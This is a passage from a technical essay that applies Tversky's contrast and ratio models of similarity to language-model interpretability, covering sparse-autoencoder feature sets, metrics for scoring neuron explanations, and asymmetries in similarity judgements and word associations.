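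A practical check is to compute a neuron's token list with several dictionaries and keep only the tokens that rank high in most of them. This requires training several dictionaries, whereas finding the nearest tokens by dot product requires only the model's weights.

### Where to draw the line

An autoencoder outputs a number for each latent, which must be converted to present or absent to form a feature set. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which compares the active latents of texts in different languages and scripts, counts a latent as present if its output is above zero. Its autoencoders set a latent's output to zero below a learned threshold, so a latent counts only if it passes that threshold. Other researchers use the latent's average activation as the cutoff.

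Suppose the activations for *latte* are 5 for "drink", 2 for "hot", 0.6 for "milky" and between 0.3 and 0.5 for three latents that the neuron lacks. With a cutoff of zero, the contrast score is 1.8, as before. With a cutoff of 1, only "drink" and "hot" remain, and the score falls to 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2. The ratio model's score, with both weights set to 0.5, rises from 0.60 to 0.67, because the cutoff removes all three latents that the neuron lacks but only one that it shares with *latte*. The cutoff on k · d_j, which determines the neuron's own features, is also arbitrary.

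Using amounts instead of sets, as the Tversky layers do, would reduce the problem, because a latent that barely clears the threshold would then add very little to the score.

### Feature sets that change with context

If latents behaved like Tversky's features, a yellow shovel would have all the features of a shovel plus some for being yellow. Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 nouns, adding up to five adjectives to each and recording which latents were active on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active for the bare noun were inactive once adjectives were added, and this share rose with each further adjective.

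They divided the number of latents that only the bare noun has by the total number of latents it has. This share is 1 minus the ratio model with α = 1 and β = 0, so they in effect computed an asymmetric Tversky index, though they don't present it as one. The index should be 1 with "shovel" as the subject and "yellow shovel" as the referent, but they found values of roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

It is only partly clear why the latents disappear. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost ones had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may have already used the information and stopped representing it. On the noun, around 80% of these had fallen to near zero, and only a few had gone strongly negative. The pattern was much the same in a type of autoencoder designed to prevent absorption, where the losses should have been smaller if absorption were the cause. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that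 overlap between the latents' directions is enough to explain the losses. In artificial data with known features, sufficiently wide autoencoders preserved the original latents when a second feature was added, so the failure is not inherent to the method.

The features of a token in a neuron's list, such as *shovel*, therefore depend on the sentence the token appears in. Tversky expected context to change the weights of features, but here it changes which features the token has. A researcher could run the model on many sentences containing each token and weight every latent by how often it is active on that token. Like averaging activations, this would hide the contexts in which a neuron responds to a particular sense of the word.

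### Tests of feature overlap

Even an unstable feature set might produce better similarities than cosine. Bolik and colleagues compared cosine similarity with the overlap between active latents, measured by the Jaccard index, on categories from classic psychology experiments, such as birds. Shani and colleagues had earlier found that cosine similarity in language models recovers the categories fairly well but not people's sense that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

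Feature overlap did no better. When Bolik and colleagues grouped words by similarity, the best result with latents was below the best with ordinary embeddings in many settings. The correlation with people's typicality rankings was around zero in most categories. The overlap scores followed the model's own cosines more closely than they followed human judgments. The main results are for a very small model, Gemma 3 270M, but the trends were similar in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

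This is the most direct evidence so far on whether comparing features brings a model's similarities closer to people's, and the near-zero correlation is discouraging. It doesn't settle the matter for Tversky's model, because the Jaccard index gives every latent the same weight and treats the two words alike. Typicality has a clear direction, from the robin to the category of birds, so penalising the features of one side more could change the rankings. But the new weights would have to improve the correlation a great deal.

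No study appears to have used Tversky's measure to rank tokens for a neuron. The closest work is on images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) tests whether a latent has a single meaning by computing the Tversky index between the sets of active latents for pairs of images that activate it, then averaging over the pairs. Pichat and colleagues asked a similar question about the tokens on a neuron's list, but used cosine similarity.

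CLIP's latents scored highest on an existing score that uses cosine. CLIP is an image and text model whose image vectors have an average cosine of 0.52 with one another, compared with 0.33 and 0.07 for the other two models. The Tversky score narrowed the gaps between the models, which fits the earlier point that feature matching is less sensitive to a component that all vectors share.

Filus and Pokuciński also checked whether autoencoders with higher average scores had latents that mattered more. They removed the latents most relevant to a class of images and measured how far accuracy for that class fell. With four latents removed, the Tversky score correlated more strongly than the cosine score with the fall in accuracy across the 18 autoencoders for CLIP, the model where cosine was most distorted (0.86 versus 0.65). For the other two models, the cosine score had the stronger correlation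 (0.89 versus 0.88 and 0.75 versus 0.62).

The score also depends on how many latents are active. Two images that share only the latent in question score 1/19 if each has ten active latents, but 1/127 if each has 64. Sparser autoencoders can therefore get higher scores without having cleaner latents.

Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, which makes their measure the Jaccard index, and leave the asymmetric version to future work. The asymmetric version could show little about direction in their design, because the images in each pair come in random order and swapping α and β would not change the average.

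## Direction in judging whether an explanation fits a neuron

An explanation is a claim about a neuron, so the two have different roles, unlike the paired images that Filus and Pokuciński compared, which had the same role and could be swapped. The explanation can be wrong by covering tokens that do not activate the neuron or by leaving out tokens that do. Anyone scoring explanations has to decide how much each error counts, and can express that decision with the weights α and β of the ratio model.

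### Precision and recall as ratio models

Let E be the set of tokens an explanation covers and N the set of tokens that activate the neuron. In the earlier examples the sets contained features, but these contain tokens, and for now f simply counts them. With the explanation as the subject, the ratio model is

S(E,N) = |E∩N| / (|E∩N| + α|E−N| + β|N−E|).

E−N contains the false positives, and N−E contains the false negatives. Four choices of weights give scores that researchers already use. Tversky listed three of these scores as older models of similarity. The fourth is recall, which is precision with E and N swapped.

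Suppose a neuron activates on ten tokens, all hot drinks. The explanation "coffee drinks" covers four of these and nothing else, while "drinks" covers all ten, plus ten cold drinks.

| Score | α | β | What it measures | "coffee drinks" | "drinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0 | share of covered tokens that activate the neuron | 1 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.57 | 0.67 |
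| Intersection over union | 1 | 1 | share of all tokens in either set that are in both | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 0 | 1 | share of activating tokens that the explanation covers | 0.4 | 1 |

In general, "coffee drinks" scores 1/(1 + 1.5β) and "drinks" scores 1/(1 + α), so "drinks" scores higher whenever α is less than 1.5β. If the weights add up to 1, "drinks" scores higher when α is below 0.6, and "coffee drinks" scores higher when α is above 0.6. The correct explanation, "hot drinks", scores 1 for any weights, but precision also gives "coffee drinks" a score of 1, and recall does the same for "drinks".

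As with the token rankings, doubling both weights changes the scores but not their order, so F1 and intersection over union always rank explanations in the same order, even explanations of different neurons.

The choice of unequal weights depends on how much harm each error does. Salehi, Erdogmus and Gholipour (2017), in *Tversky loss function for image segmentation using 3D fully convolutional deep networks*, trained a network to mark multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, where missing a lesion is worse than marking healthy tissue. With equal weights of 0.5, the network found 50% of the lesion tissue. With 0.3 on false positives and 0.7 on false negatives, it found 57%, and F1 rose from 53% to 56%. With 0.1 and 0.9, it found 66%, but F1 fell to 46%. The study covered only 15 patients and compared the weights on the test scans themselves, so the gain from the best pair may be somewhat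 inflated. By the same logic, someone who uses an explanation to find every text that might activate a neuron should give false negatives more weight, and someone who needs to rely on each predicted activation should give false positives more.

The result also depends on whether f counts each token once or every time it occurs. If the ten cold drinks together occur a tenth as often as the ten hot ones, counting every occurrence raises the precision of "drinks" from 0.5 to 0.91.

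### Simulated activations

Much of today's scoring goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023), which used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some test passages, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The average score was about 0.15. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but considered most of those neurons not very interesting.

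Correlation is not a ratio model, because it also takes account of the tokens in neither set. But if activations and guesses are both yes or no, and those other tokens vastly outnumber the rest, it comes very close to

|E∩N| / √(|E| × |N|),

which is the cosine of the two sets. It would be about 0.63 for "coffee drinks" and 0.71 for "drinks". Over ordinary text, then, correlation treats the explanation and the neuron symmetrically.

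Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that each score came from ten test passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. They give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but it can still get a perfect score unless "2001" turns up in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%.

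Huang and colleagues therefore tested for both kinds of error. They randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that each explanation covers and put them into sentences. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered it. For instance, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" did not activate on one instance of *Thursday* but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

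On average, the explanations had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so those paired with their own neurons contained information. But F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original scores. All 300 neurons had scored between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes a strong correlation unlikely, but within that range a higher score evidently did not mean a better explanation.

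### Which scores detect a wrong explanation

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores by damaging correct explanations. In one test they removed half of an explanation's labels at random, making it too narrow. In the other they added as many random labels as it already had, making it too broad. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons from image and language models and on idealised ones.

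Only correlation, cosine, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Recall never fell when the explanation became too broad. When the explanation became too narrow, precision fell for only 46% of real neurons and never for idealised neurons.

Under the ratio model, removing half of the labels from an explanation that fits perfectly lowers its score from 1 to 1/(1 + β), and doubling them lowers it to 1/(1 + α). Any ratio model whose weights are both clearly above zero therefore passes the tests in this idealised case. The tests rule out using precision or recall alone, but they give no reason to prefer equal weights.

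Accuracy, the share of all tokens classified correctly, failed both tests. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the explanation "drinks" misclassifies ten tokens, so its accuracy is 99.98%. An explanation that covers no tokens also misclassifies ten and gets the same score. Under Tversky's matching assumption, features that neither object has do not affect similarity, which avoids this problem.

Correlation passed on a uniform sample of inputs but failed with a sample like the one Bills and colleagues used. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the 0.2% with the highest activations and 25 at random from all inputs, which makes a highly activating input about 500 times as likely to enter the sample as any other. If the same sampling is applied to a ratio model, and the neuron activates only on those top inputs, false positives become 500 times rarer relative to everything else. The expected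 counts then give

S(E,N) = |E∩N| / (|E∩N| + (α/500)|E−N| + β|N−E|).

So the sampling unintentionally reduces α. F1 computed this way would be about 0.999 for "drinks" and still 0.57 for "coffee drinks", almost the same as recall. Such a score hardly penalises broad explanations, which may help explain why one of OpenAI's researchers noticed during the project that explanations were too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons with known functions, such as those in a model's final layer, to measure how reliably each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, cosine 0.87, F1 and intersection over union 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67. Correlation on the biased sample scored only 0.66. The yes-or-no scores probably did worse than correlation because they discard the strength of each activation. Precision did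 almost as well as F1, so weights that favour precision might do at least as well as F1's equal weights, but none of the 18 scores was a ratio model with weights between those of precision and F1.

### Scores in use in 2026

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two dominant scoring systems, OpenAI's simulation and EleutherAI's Delphi. Delphi is about 150 times cheaper because a language model only has to decide whether a unit activates somewhere in a passage, a task called detection. In a variant called fuzzing, the model decides whether marked tokens in the passage fit the explanation. Researchers now mostly apply these tests to the latents of sparse autoencoders, but the tests also work for neurons.

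Detection and fuzzing usually compare passages that activate the unit with random ones that do not. A typical score is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of inactive items correctly rejected. Over the whole vocabulary, "drinks" would score 0.9999 because it correctly rejects almost every token that does not activate the neuron, while "coffee drinks" would score 0.7. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, balanced accuracy fell for only 54% of real neurons when the explanation became too broad. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of the same two shares, using four active and four inactive passages per latent. This is not a ratio model either, and it would hardly penalise "drinks" unless the inactive passages happened to mention cold drinks.

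Language models can also get high scores for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 small and reconstructed which tokens had been marked. Inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average, and active ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. On 500 further latents, a different counting rule that was not given this number reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

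OpenAI's neuron data have a similar flaw, because each file lists the five top-activating passages first. For 400 of those neurons, Chen found that a rule based only on this order scored 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations from the explanations scored 0.160. The explanations are still informative. On passages cut at random points, which removed the clue from the position of the highest activation, another model's guesses correlated at 0.331 with the real activations of 49 latents when it had the right explanation, and at 0.013 when it had another latent's explanation. Chen concludes that a score on the existing data is little evidence about an explanation, but did not find that published rankings are wrong.

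Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, give a separate reason to distrust small differences in scores. They found that the text, the random choice of examples, the model that writes the explanations and the wording of the explanations together affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did. In Pythia-160M, the choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The ten latents with the highest simulation or detection scores on one set of examples overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. To show that one pair of weights produces better explanations than another, a researcher would need to repeat the comparison with many sets of examples.

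Neurons tend to score lower than latents, but how much lower depends on the test. In one layer of Gemma 3 270M, *DUNE* (2026) reports general interpretability scores of 63.4 for neurons and 80.2 for the latents of a small autoencoder. On simulation, neurons score 2.0 and latents 6.8.

People can use good descriptions to predict when a latent will activate. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of 30 latents and predicted whether each would activate on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 12 of the 15 passages that activated the latent and for all 15 that did not, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. However, the latents came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, and high precision is easy to achieve if the inactive passages are unrelated to the description.

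### Testing descriptions on inputs and outputs

Sampling can also favour narrow explanations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model read each description and write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. A description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. "Coffee drinks" would pass easily, because the test doesn't check whether the unit also activates on *tea*. "Drinks" would probably pass as well, since some of its sentences would mention hot drinks. Oikarinen and colleagues found more generally that scores based on newly generated examples favour explanations that are too specific.

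Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the effect on the output separately. They amplified a unit while the model generated text, did the same for two random units, and asked a language model which of the three sets of texts matched the description. Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test, and those based on promoted tokens did better on the output test, often by a large margin, up to 15% to 30%. No choice of α and β can replace the output test, because both weights apply to the same set N of activating inputs. Huang and colleagues also tested effects on the output by swapping a neuron's activation between prompts, such as versions of "The year after 2023 is" with different years. They found no evidence that the neurons passed the concepts in their explanations on to the output.

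Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 latents whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the description from promoted tokens was broader. In this last group, if both descriptions were scored against the activating tokens, the weights could determine which scored higher, as with "coffee drinks" and "drinks".

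N is often incomplete. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents that had not activated anywhere in a large dataset and tried prompts based on the tokens those latents promote or suppress. This activated 62% of the latents trained on the residual stream and 9% of those trained on feed-forward layers. For most, a start marker and one token were enough. If a dataset misses some activating tokens, an explanation that covers them is given too many false positives, and one that leaves them out is given too few false negatives.

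### From known tokens to a new one

So far N has been known. When someone writes an explanation, they have only some activating tokens and must guess which others belong with them. In 2001 the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths analysed guesses of this kind. Suppose an item x has some property, and we want to know whether a new item y has it too. We list hypotheses, each a set of items that might be exactly the ones with the property, and weight each by how plausible it is after seeing x. Then

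P(y has it, given that x does) = (weight of hypotheses containing x and y) / (weight of hypotheses containing x).

If we treat each hypothesis as a feature of the items it contains, this becomes

f(X∩Y) / [f(X∩Y) + f(X−Y)].

That is the ratio model with a weight of 1 on features that only the known item x has and 0 on features that only the new item y has. The second weight is 0 because a hypothesis that contains y but not x is already ruled out.

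*Exhuming similarity* (Gentner, 2002) objected that Tenenbaum and Griffiths's weights are the reverse of Tversky's. Tenenbaum and Griffiths make the new item the subject of the comparison and give its distinctive features no weight, whereas Tversky gives the subject's distinctive features more weight. In the train example, the shared features weigh 5, the toy's distinctive features weigh 1, and the real train's weigh 4. The similarity of the toy to the real train is then 5/9 = 0.56, and that of the real train to the toy is 5/6 = 0.83. Tversky's model predicts the opposite order. Treating the known item as the subject would remove the conflict, and Tenenbaum and Griffiths left open which direction of inference a similarity judgment follows. *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation* (Poth, 2022) argues that Tenenbaum and Griffiths's theory complements similarity-based explanations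 rather than replaces them.

Comparisons between a neuron's tokens have a direction, because we start from tokens known to activate the neuron and ask whether another one does too. Suppose the only hypotheses are "coffee drinks", "hot drinks" and "drinks", with 4, 10 and 20 tokens, and all three are equally plausible at the start. If the known tokens are a random sample of those that activate the neuron, each hypothesis that contains them all is weighted by 1/size for every token seen. Tenenbaum and Griffiths call this preference for small sets the size principle. After *latte*, the weights are 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, so the probability that *tea* also activates the neuron is 0.15/0.4 = 0.38. If a researcher instead chose the tokens and then tested them, the size of a hypothesis would not matter, and the three would keep equal weights until a token ruled one out.

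| Tokens known to activate the neuron | *tea*, random sample | *juice*, random sample | *tea*, chosen tokens | *juice*, chosen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| latte | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| latte, mocha, espresso | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| latte, tea | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The same three coffee tokens thus make *tea* very unlikely or fairly likely, depending only on how the researcher obtained them.

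A list of top-activating tokens fits neither case. If a neuron responds to all hot drinks but most strongly to coffee, the top of its list may contain only coffee. Treating that list as a random sample would make "coffee drinks" seem almost certain, although the neuron also activates on *tea*. To use the size principle, a researcher would have to sample at random from all the tokens that activate the neuron, including those that activate it weakly.

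The calculation also needs a cutoff for what counts as activation, and it assumes that a token either activates the neuron or doesn't, whatever the context. Most importantly, the calculation works only if one of the hypotheses is right. For the GPT-2 XL neuron that responds to alcohol, sweets and countries, none of the three meanings covers all of the tokens *whiskey*, *vanilla* and *Denmark*, so each is ruled out. Only a very broad hypothesis such as "nouns" would fit all three tokens, and it would wrongly predict that *table* activates the neuron. Adding combinations such as "alcohol, sweets or countries" solves this, but there are very many of them, and the researcher has to decide in advance how plausible each one is.

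If those conditions hold, the formula supports not penalizing a new token for its own features. With one known token, f(X) is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on the weight of the features each candidate shares with that token. The earlier list that put *chocolate* ahead of *latte* and *sip* also ranked tokens by shared features alone, but its scores were not probabilities. "Drink", "hot", "sweet" and "milky" all contribute together to that neuron's activation, whereas only one of the hypotheses here can be true.

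## Where human similarity judgement and embedding geometry part ways

People weigh features differently depending on the question and the options, whereas a neuron's weights are fixed. Parts of the human process have rough counterparts in a language model, but these often behave differently.

### Features that the neuron does not read

When a token has an extra feature orthogonal to a neuron's input weights k, the contrast model lowers the token's similarity score, although the feature doesn't change k · x. The feature can still lower the neuron's activation, because the language model rescales the residual stream vector before multiplying it by k.

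Suppose k = (2, 1, 0) and two tokens have running vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 2). Both vectors have a dot product of 5 with k. RMSNorm rescales each to a length of √3, which changes the dot products to 3.87 and 2.89. The extra feature therefore reduces the second token's activation by about a quarter.

This does amount to a penalty on distinctive features, but usually a weak one. If a running vector consists of 50 equally strong features at right angles to one another, adding one more lowers the neuron's response to the others by only 1%. The penalty is also one-sided, because a feature that the neuron responds to but the token lacks doesn't lower the response. For example, if k had a third entry of 5 instead of 0, its dot product with (2, 1, 0) would still be 5.

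A closer equivalent would be a neuron with slightly negative weights on most features outside its own list, since each extra feature would subtract a little. A researcher could check for this using the sign of k · d_j for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Bolik and colleagues studied the latents of running vectors, not neuron weights, so their results don't show whether neurons have such weights.

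Human similarity judgements may differ less from embedding geometry than the contrast model suggests. When Markman and Gentner predicted similarity ratings, shared features had a much larger weight than either kind of difference.

### Subject and referent

Reversing a comparison can change which features a person considers. Tversky pointed out that "a man is like a tree" implies that the man has roots, while "a tree is like a man" implies that the tree has a life history. The comparison between a neuron and a token can't be reversed this way, because the neuron's weights never become the input.

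Word order is a more likely source of asymmetry. In GPT-style models, attention brings in information only from earlier positions. In "North Korea is similar to China", the running vector at *China* can contain information about *North Korea*, but not the other way round. Swapping the countries reverses this, so neurons can respond differently to the two sentences.

This makes an asymmetry possible but doesn't determine its direction. A true equivalent of Tversky's effect would require the first item's distinctive features to count for more than the second's across many pairs, and the asymmetry to grow with the difference in salience. Most of the relevant evidence comes from asking models for ratings.

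### Ratings that models give when asked

*Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (Uprety, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, on Tversky and Gati's 21 pairs of countries. The study used three wordings and four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the answers are), giving 96 combinations of model, wording and temperature. A combination counted as human-like if ratings were significantly higher when the less prominent country came first, and did not differ significantly when one prompt contained both orders.

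The paper's text says nine combinations met both conditions, but its table lists eight. About five of the 96 would pass the first test by chance at the 5% threshold that Uprety and colleagues used. GPT-4 qualified at only one temperature. Three of the eight combinations asked "how similar are" the two countries, which makes neither country the subject, so Tversky would have expected no asymmetry. Uprety and colleagues conclude that the models mostly show no significant asymmetry. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

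The second condition is also a doubtful test of human likeness. Uprety and colleagues assumed that most people would give identical ratings if they saw both orders together. But Bowdle and Medin found their largest asymmetry when the same people rated both orders. A model that gives the same rating twice, as GPT-4 and the two Llama 3 models did, may be more consistent than people.

A model's similarity ratings are also weak evidence about its geometry. Every layer contributes to the answer, so a model could rate a pair differently when its terms are reversed, even though the cosine similarity of their vectors is the same in both orders. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compares people's choices of which of two terms was more similar to a third with similarities computed from the vectors at each layer and, separately, with the models' answers to a prompt. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations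 from language prediction* (2025) tests vectors against people's choices of the odd one out in more than 450,000 sets of three.

Neither design can detect an asymmetry. An odd-one-out question doesn't make any item the subject of the comparison, and in the other task people always compare the other two terms with the third. A better test would ask people to judge similarity in both directions and compute a directional score from the vectors.

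### Questions that change the weights

People weigh features differently depending on the question. In *Using Tversky’s contrast model to investigate how features of similarity affect judgments*, Galesic, Goode and colleagues (2018) used adjectives to describe invented citizens of 15th-century Florence. Respondents chose between a pair with six adjectives per person and a pair with two. On average, 49% of one group chose the six-adjective pair as more similar, and 62% of another group chose it as less similar. These add up to 111% instead of 100%, the same pattern as with the two Germanys in Tversky and Gati's experiment.

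A neuron's input weights k are the same for every prompt, but attention can change the vector they are multiplied by. In terms of a sparse autoencoder, a prompt can change the amount h_j(x) of each feature, while k · d_j, the dot product of the weights with the feature's direction, stays fixed. The prompt would act like a change in Tversky's salience function f if it scaled a given feature by the same factor for every token.

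An experiment on years comes fairly close to this. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of all pairs of years from 1525 to 2524. In most models, the ratings best fitted a distance that depends on how far each year is from 2025. For two years i and j on the same side of 2025, it is

|log|2025 − i| − log|2025 − j||.

The years 2015 and 2020 are then 0.69 apart, while 1815 and 1820 are 0.02 apart. How close two figures seemed depended on how the prompt described them. When it called them numbers instead of years, most models' ratings fitted a different formula, |log i − log j|, which has no reference year.

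Li and colleagues also looked for neurons responsible for the pattern in the ten models with public weights. They gave each model the same digits after the word "Year" and after the word "Number" and recorded activations at the last digit. Typically, 0.7% to 1.7% of feed-forward neurons responded much more strongly to the "Year" version for almost every year. The weights and the last digit were the same in both cases, so the difference must have reached the neurons through attention.

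In several models, the average activation of the 1,000 neurons with the largest differences was lowest near the reference year and rose with distance from it in either direction. A list of the top-activating years would show mostly distant years, so a reader might not realize that the response depends on distance from the present.

The evidence is only correlational, because Li and colleagues did not change these neurons' activations to see whether the ratings changed. They also fixed the reference year at 2025. Another method, which looked for the period when neighbouring years seemed least similar, gave dates from 2010 to 2024 for the five models with relatively clear results. The distance formula is also symmetric, so a reference point in this sense doesn't make 1990 more similar to 2025 than 2025 is to 1990.

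### Options that change the weights

The other options in a comparison can also change how similar two things seem. Goldstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated *sunrise* and *sunset* as less similar than *sunrise* and *sunbeam* when they saw the pairs separately. When they compared *sunset* and *sunbeam* with *sunrise* at the same time, the order reversed. People who see only *sunrise* and *sunset* notice the difference in time of day, while adding a third word makes the many features the two share more noticeable.

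Galesic and colleagues found a large effect when they asked 62 people which of three Florentines was most similar to a fourth. Replacing one of the three with someone who resembled a different option shifted the choices between the remaining two by 22 percentage points on average. But each replacement could also split first choices with the option it resembled, as Norway does with Sweden, so the design can't show how much of the shift came from new feature weights.

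Options compete at a language model's output too, but in a simpler way. Softmax makes the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depend only on their own scores:

p(s)/p(t) = exp(score of s − score of t).

Under softmax, if a third token becomes more likely, it takes probability from the others in proportion to what they had, so Norway would take the same fraction of Hungary's probability as of Sweden's. With fixed scores, softmax therefore reproduces neither a change in feature weights nor the human pattern of split choices.

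If the prompt lists the options, however, attention can change the scores themselves. An equivalent of Tversky's diagnosticity would strengthen the features that separate the listed options into groups. A researcher could test for this by swapping one option in a prompt, as Galesic and colleagues did, and checking whether those features become stronger in the running vectors of the other options. The new option would have to come before the others, because attention can't carry information back to earlier positions.

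### Word associations

Associations between words are much less symmetric than similarity ratings. In *Topics in semantic representation*, Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2007) analysed data from people who wrote down the first word that a cue brought to mind. In 86% of 45,063 associated pairs, the association was at least ten times as likely in one direction as in the other. For example, people readily answer *keg* with *beer* but seldom answer *beer* with *keg*. In 79% of these asymmetric pairs, the more frequent word was the more likely response.

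The data also contain many violations of the triangle inequality. *Asteroid* strongly suggests *belt*, and *belt* strongly suggests *buckle*, but *asteroid* hardly ever suggests *buckle*. Cosine restricts such patterns, because the angle between the first and third words can't exceed the sum of the other two angles:

cos(a,c) ≥ cos(a,b) cos(b,c) − sin(a,b) sin(b,c).

If *belt* has a cosine of 0.9 with each of two other words, their cosine with each other must be at least 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. If *belt* has a cosine of only 0.7 with each, that minimum drops to −0.02, so the limit matters only for very close neighbours.

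If two words each have a high enough cosine with a third, they can't have a low cosine with each other. Griffiths and colleagues found the effect of this limit in latent semantic analysis, an older method that computes word vectors from the documents in which words occur. *Asteroid* and *buckle* are both associated with *belt* but not with each other, yet among 4,470 words, *buckle* had the 41st highest cosine with *asteroid*, ahead of *impact*. The dot product doesn't have this limit, and it also predicted people's word associations slightly better.

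They compared both measures with a topic model, which learned 1,700 topics, or groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Each word has a probability under each topic. To predict a response, the model infers likely topics from the cue, then likely words from those topics.

| Method | Median rank of people's most common response | Cues for which the method's top word was that response |
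|---|---|---|
| Cosine of word vectors | 31 | 11.5% |
| Dot product of word vectors | 28 | 14.2% |
| Topic model | 18 | 16.2% |

If all topics are equally likely beforehand, the topic model's prediction has the form of Tversky's ratio model, with topics as features, a weight of 1 on topics that only the cue has, and a weight of 0 on topics that only the response has. In this case, a feature model with unequal weights does better than cosine on human data.

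The unequal weights explain less of this than one might expect. By Bayes' rule,

P(b given a)/P(a given b) = P(b)/P(a),

so the topic model always predicts that the word it considers more frequent is the likelier response. It got the direction right for 79.8% of the lopsided pairs, which is statistically no better than using word frequency alone. Its advantage over the vectors probably comes from the topics themselves, since *belt* can share one topic with *asteroid* and another with *buckle*.

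### Directional scores from symmetric dot products

Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, asked whether newer word vectors could do the same. They tested Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one vector whatever its context, and turned dot products into probabilities with a softmax:

p(b given a) = exp(a · b)/Z(a),

where Z(a) is the sum of exp(a · w) over all possible responses w.

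With this formula, symmetric dot products in two dimensions can produce both an asymmetry and a chain of associations like the one people show. Suppose the only words are *asteroid* at (2, 0), *belt* at (2, 2) and *buckle* at (0, 2), and no word can be a response to itself. The dot product of *belt* with each of the others is 4, and the dot product of *asteroid* and *buckle* is 0. *Asteroid* then prompts *belt* with a probability of 0.98, but *belt* prompts *asteroid* with a probability of only 0.5, because *buckle* is an equally likely response. *Belt* also prompts *buckle* with a probability of 0.5, while *asteroid* prompts *buckle* with a probability of 0.02.

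The ratio of the two directions is Z(b)/Z(a), so each word again contributes a single number. As in Holman's model of item biases, the asymmetries can't form a cycle.

The trained vectors captured only part of the asymmetry in people's word associations. Nematzadeh and colleagues correlated predicted and observed asymmetries for 7,096 pairs that people had produced in both directions. The best GloVe vectors, trained on about 6 billion words, reached a correlation of 0.48, and the best Word2Vec vectors reached 0.20. The topic model reached 0.49 after training on only 8 million words. For overall association strength, replacing cosine with the conditional probability raised the correlation for the best GloVe vectors only from 0.24 to 0.27.

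The vectors did worse on the triangle inequality. When the first two associations in a chain were very strong, the third was never weak, though it often was for people and for the topic model. This part of the test used vectors trained on the small collection of text, and because of an implementation error, the researchers' own GloVe models could use only default settings. The *belt* example shows that the formula allows a weak third association, so the failure comes from the trained vectors.

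A modern language model also applies softmax to dot products, but one of the vectors is the running vector, which depends on the whole context, so the model's asymmetries don't have to follow the formula with one number per word. We therefore can't infer from results for Word2Vec and GloVe how well a current model's running vectors would match human associations.

*Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) proposes another directional score. It trains a linear classifier to recognise words and uses the classifier's confusions to measure similarity, so the score from one word to another can differ from the reverse. Researchers can also make similarity depend on the available options by training the classifier on a chosen set of words. As with confusions between letters, however, an asymmetry might reflect a general tendency to give one answer. Researchers would need to test separately whether the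 scores match human similarity judgements.

### Words that are neighbours of many others

*Apple*, *orange* and *banana* should all be very similar to *fruit*. In a 1986 analysis that Griffiths and colleagues summarise, Tversky and J. Wesley Hutchinson pointed out that low-dimensional spaces limit how many items can have a focal item like *fruit* as their nearest neighbour. On a line, one point can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others, and in a plane, of at most five.

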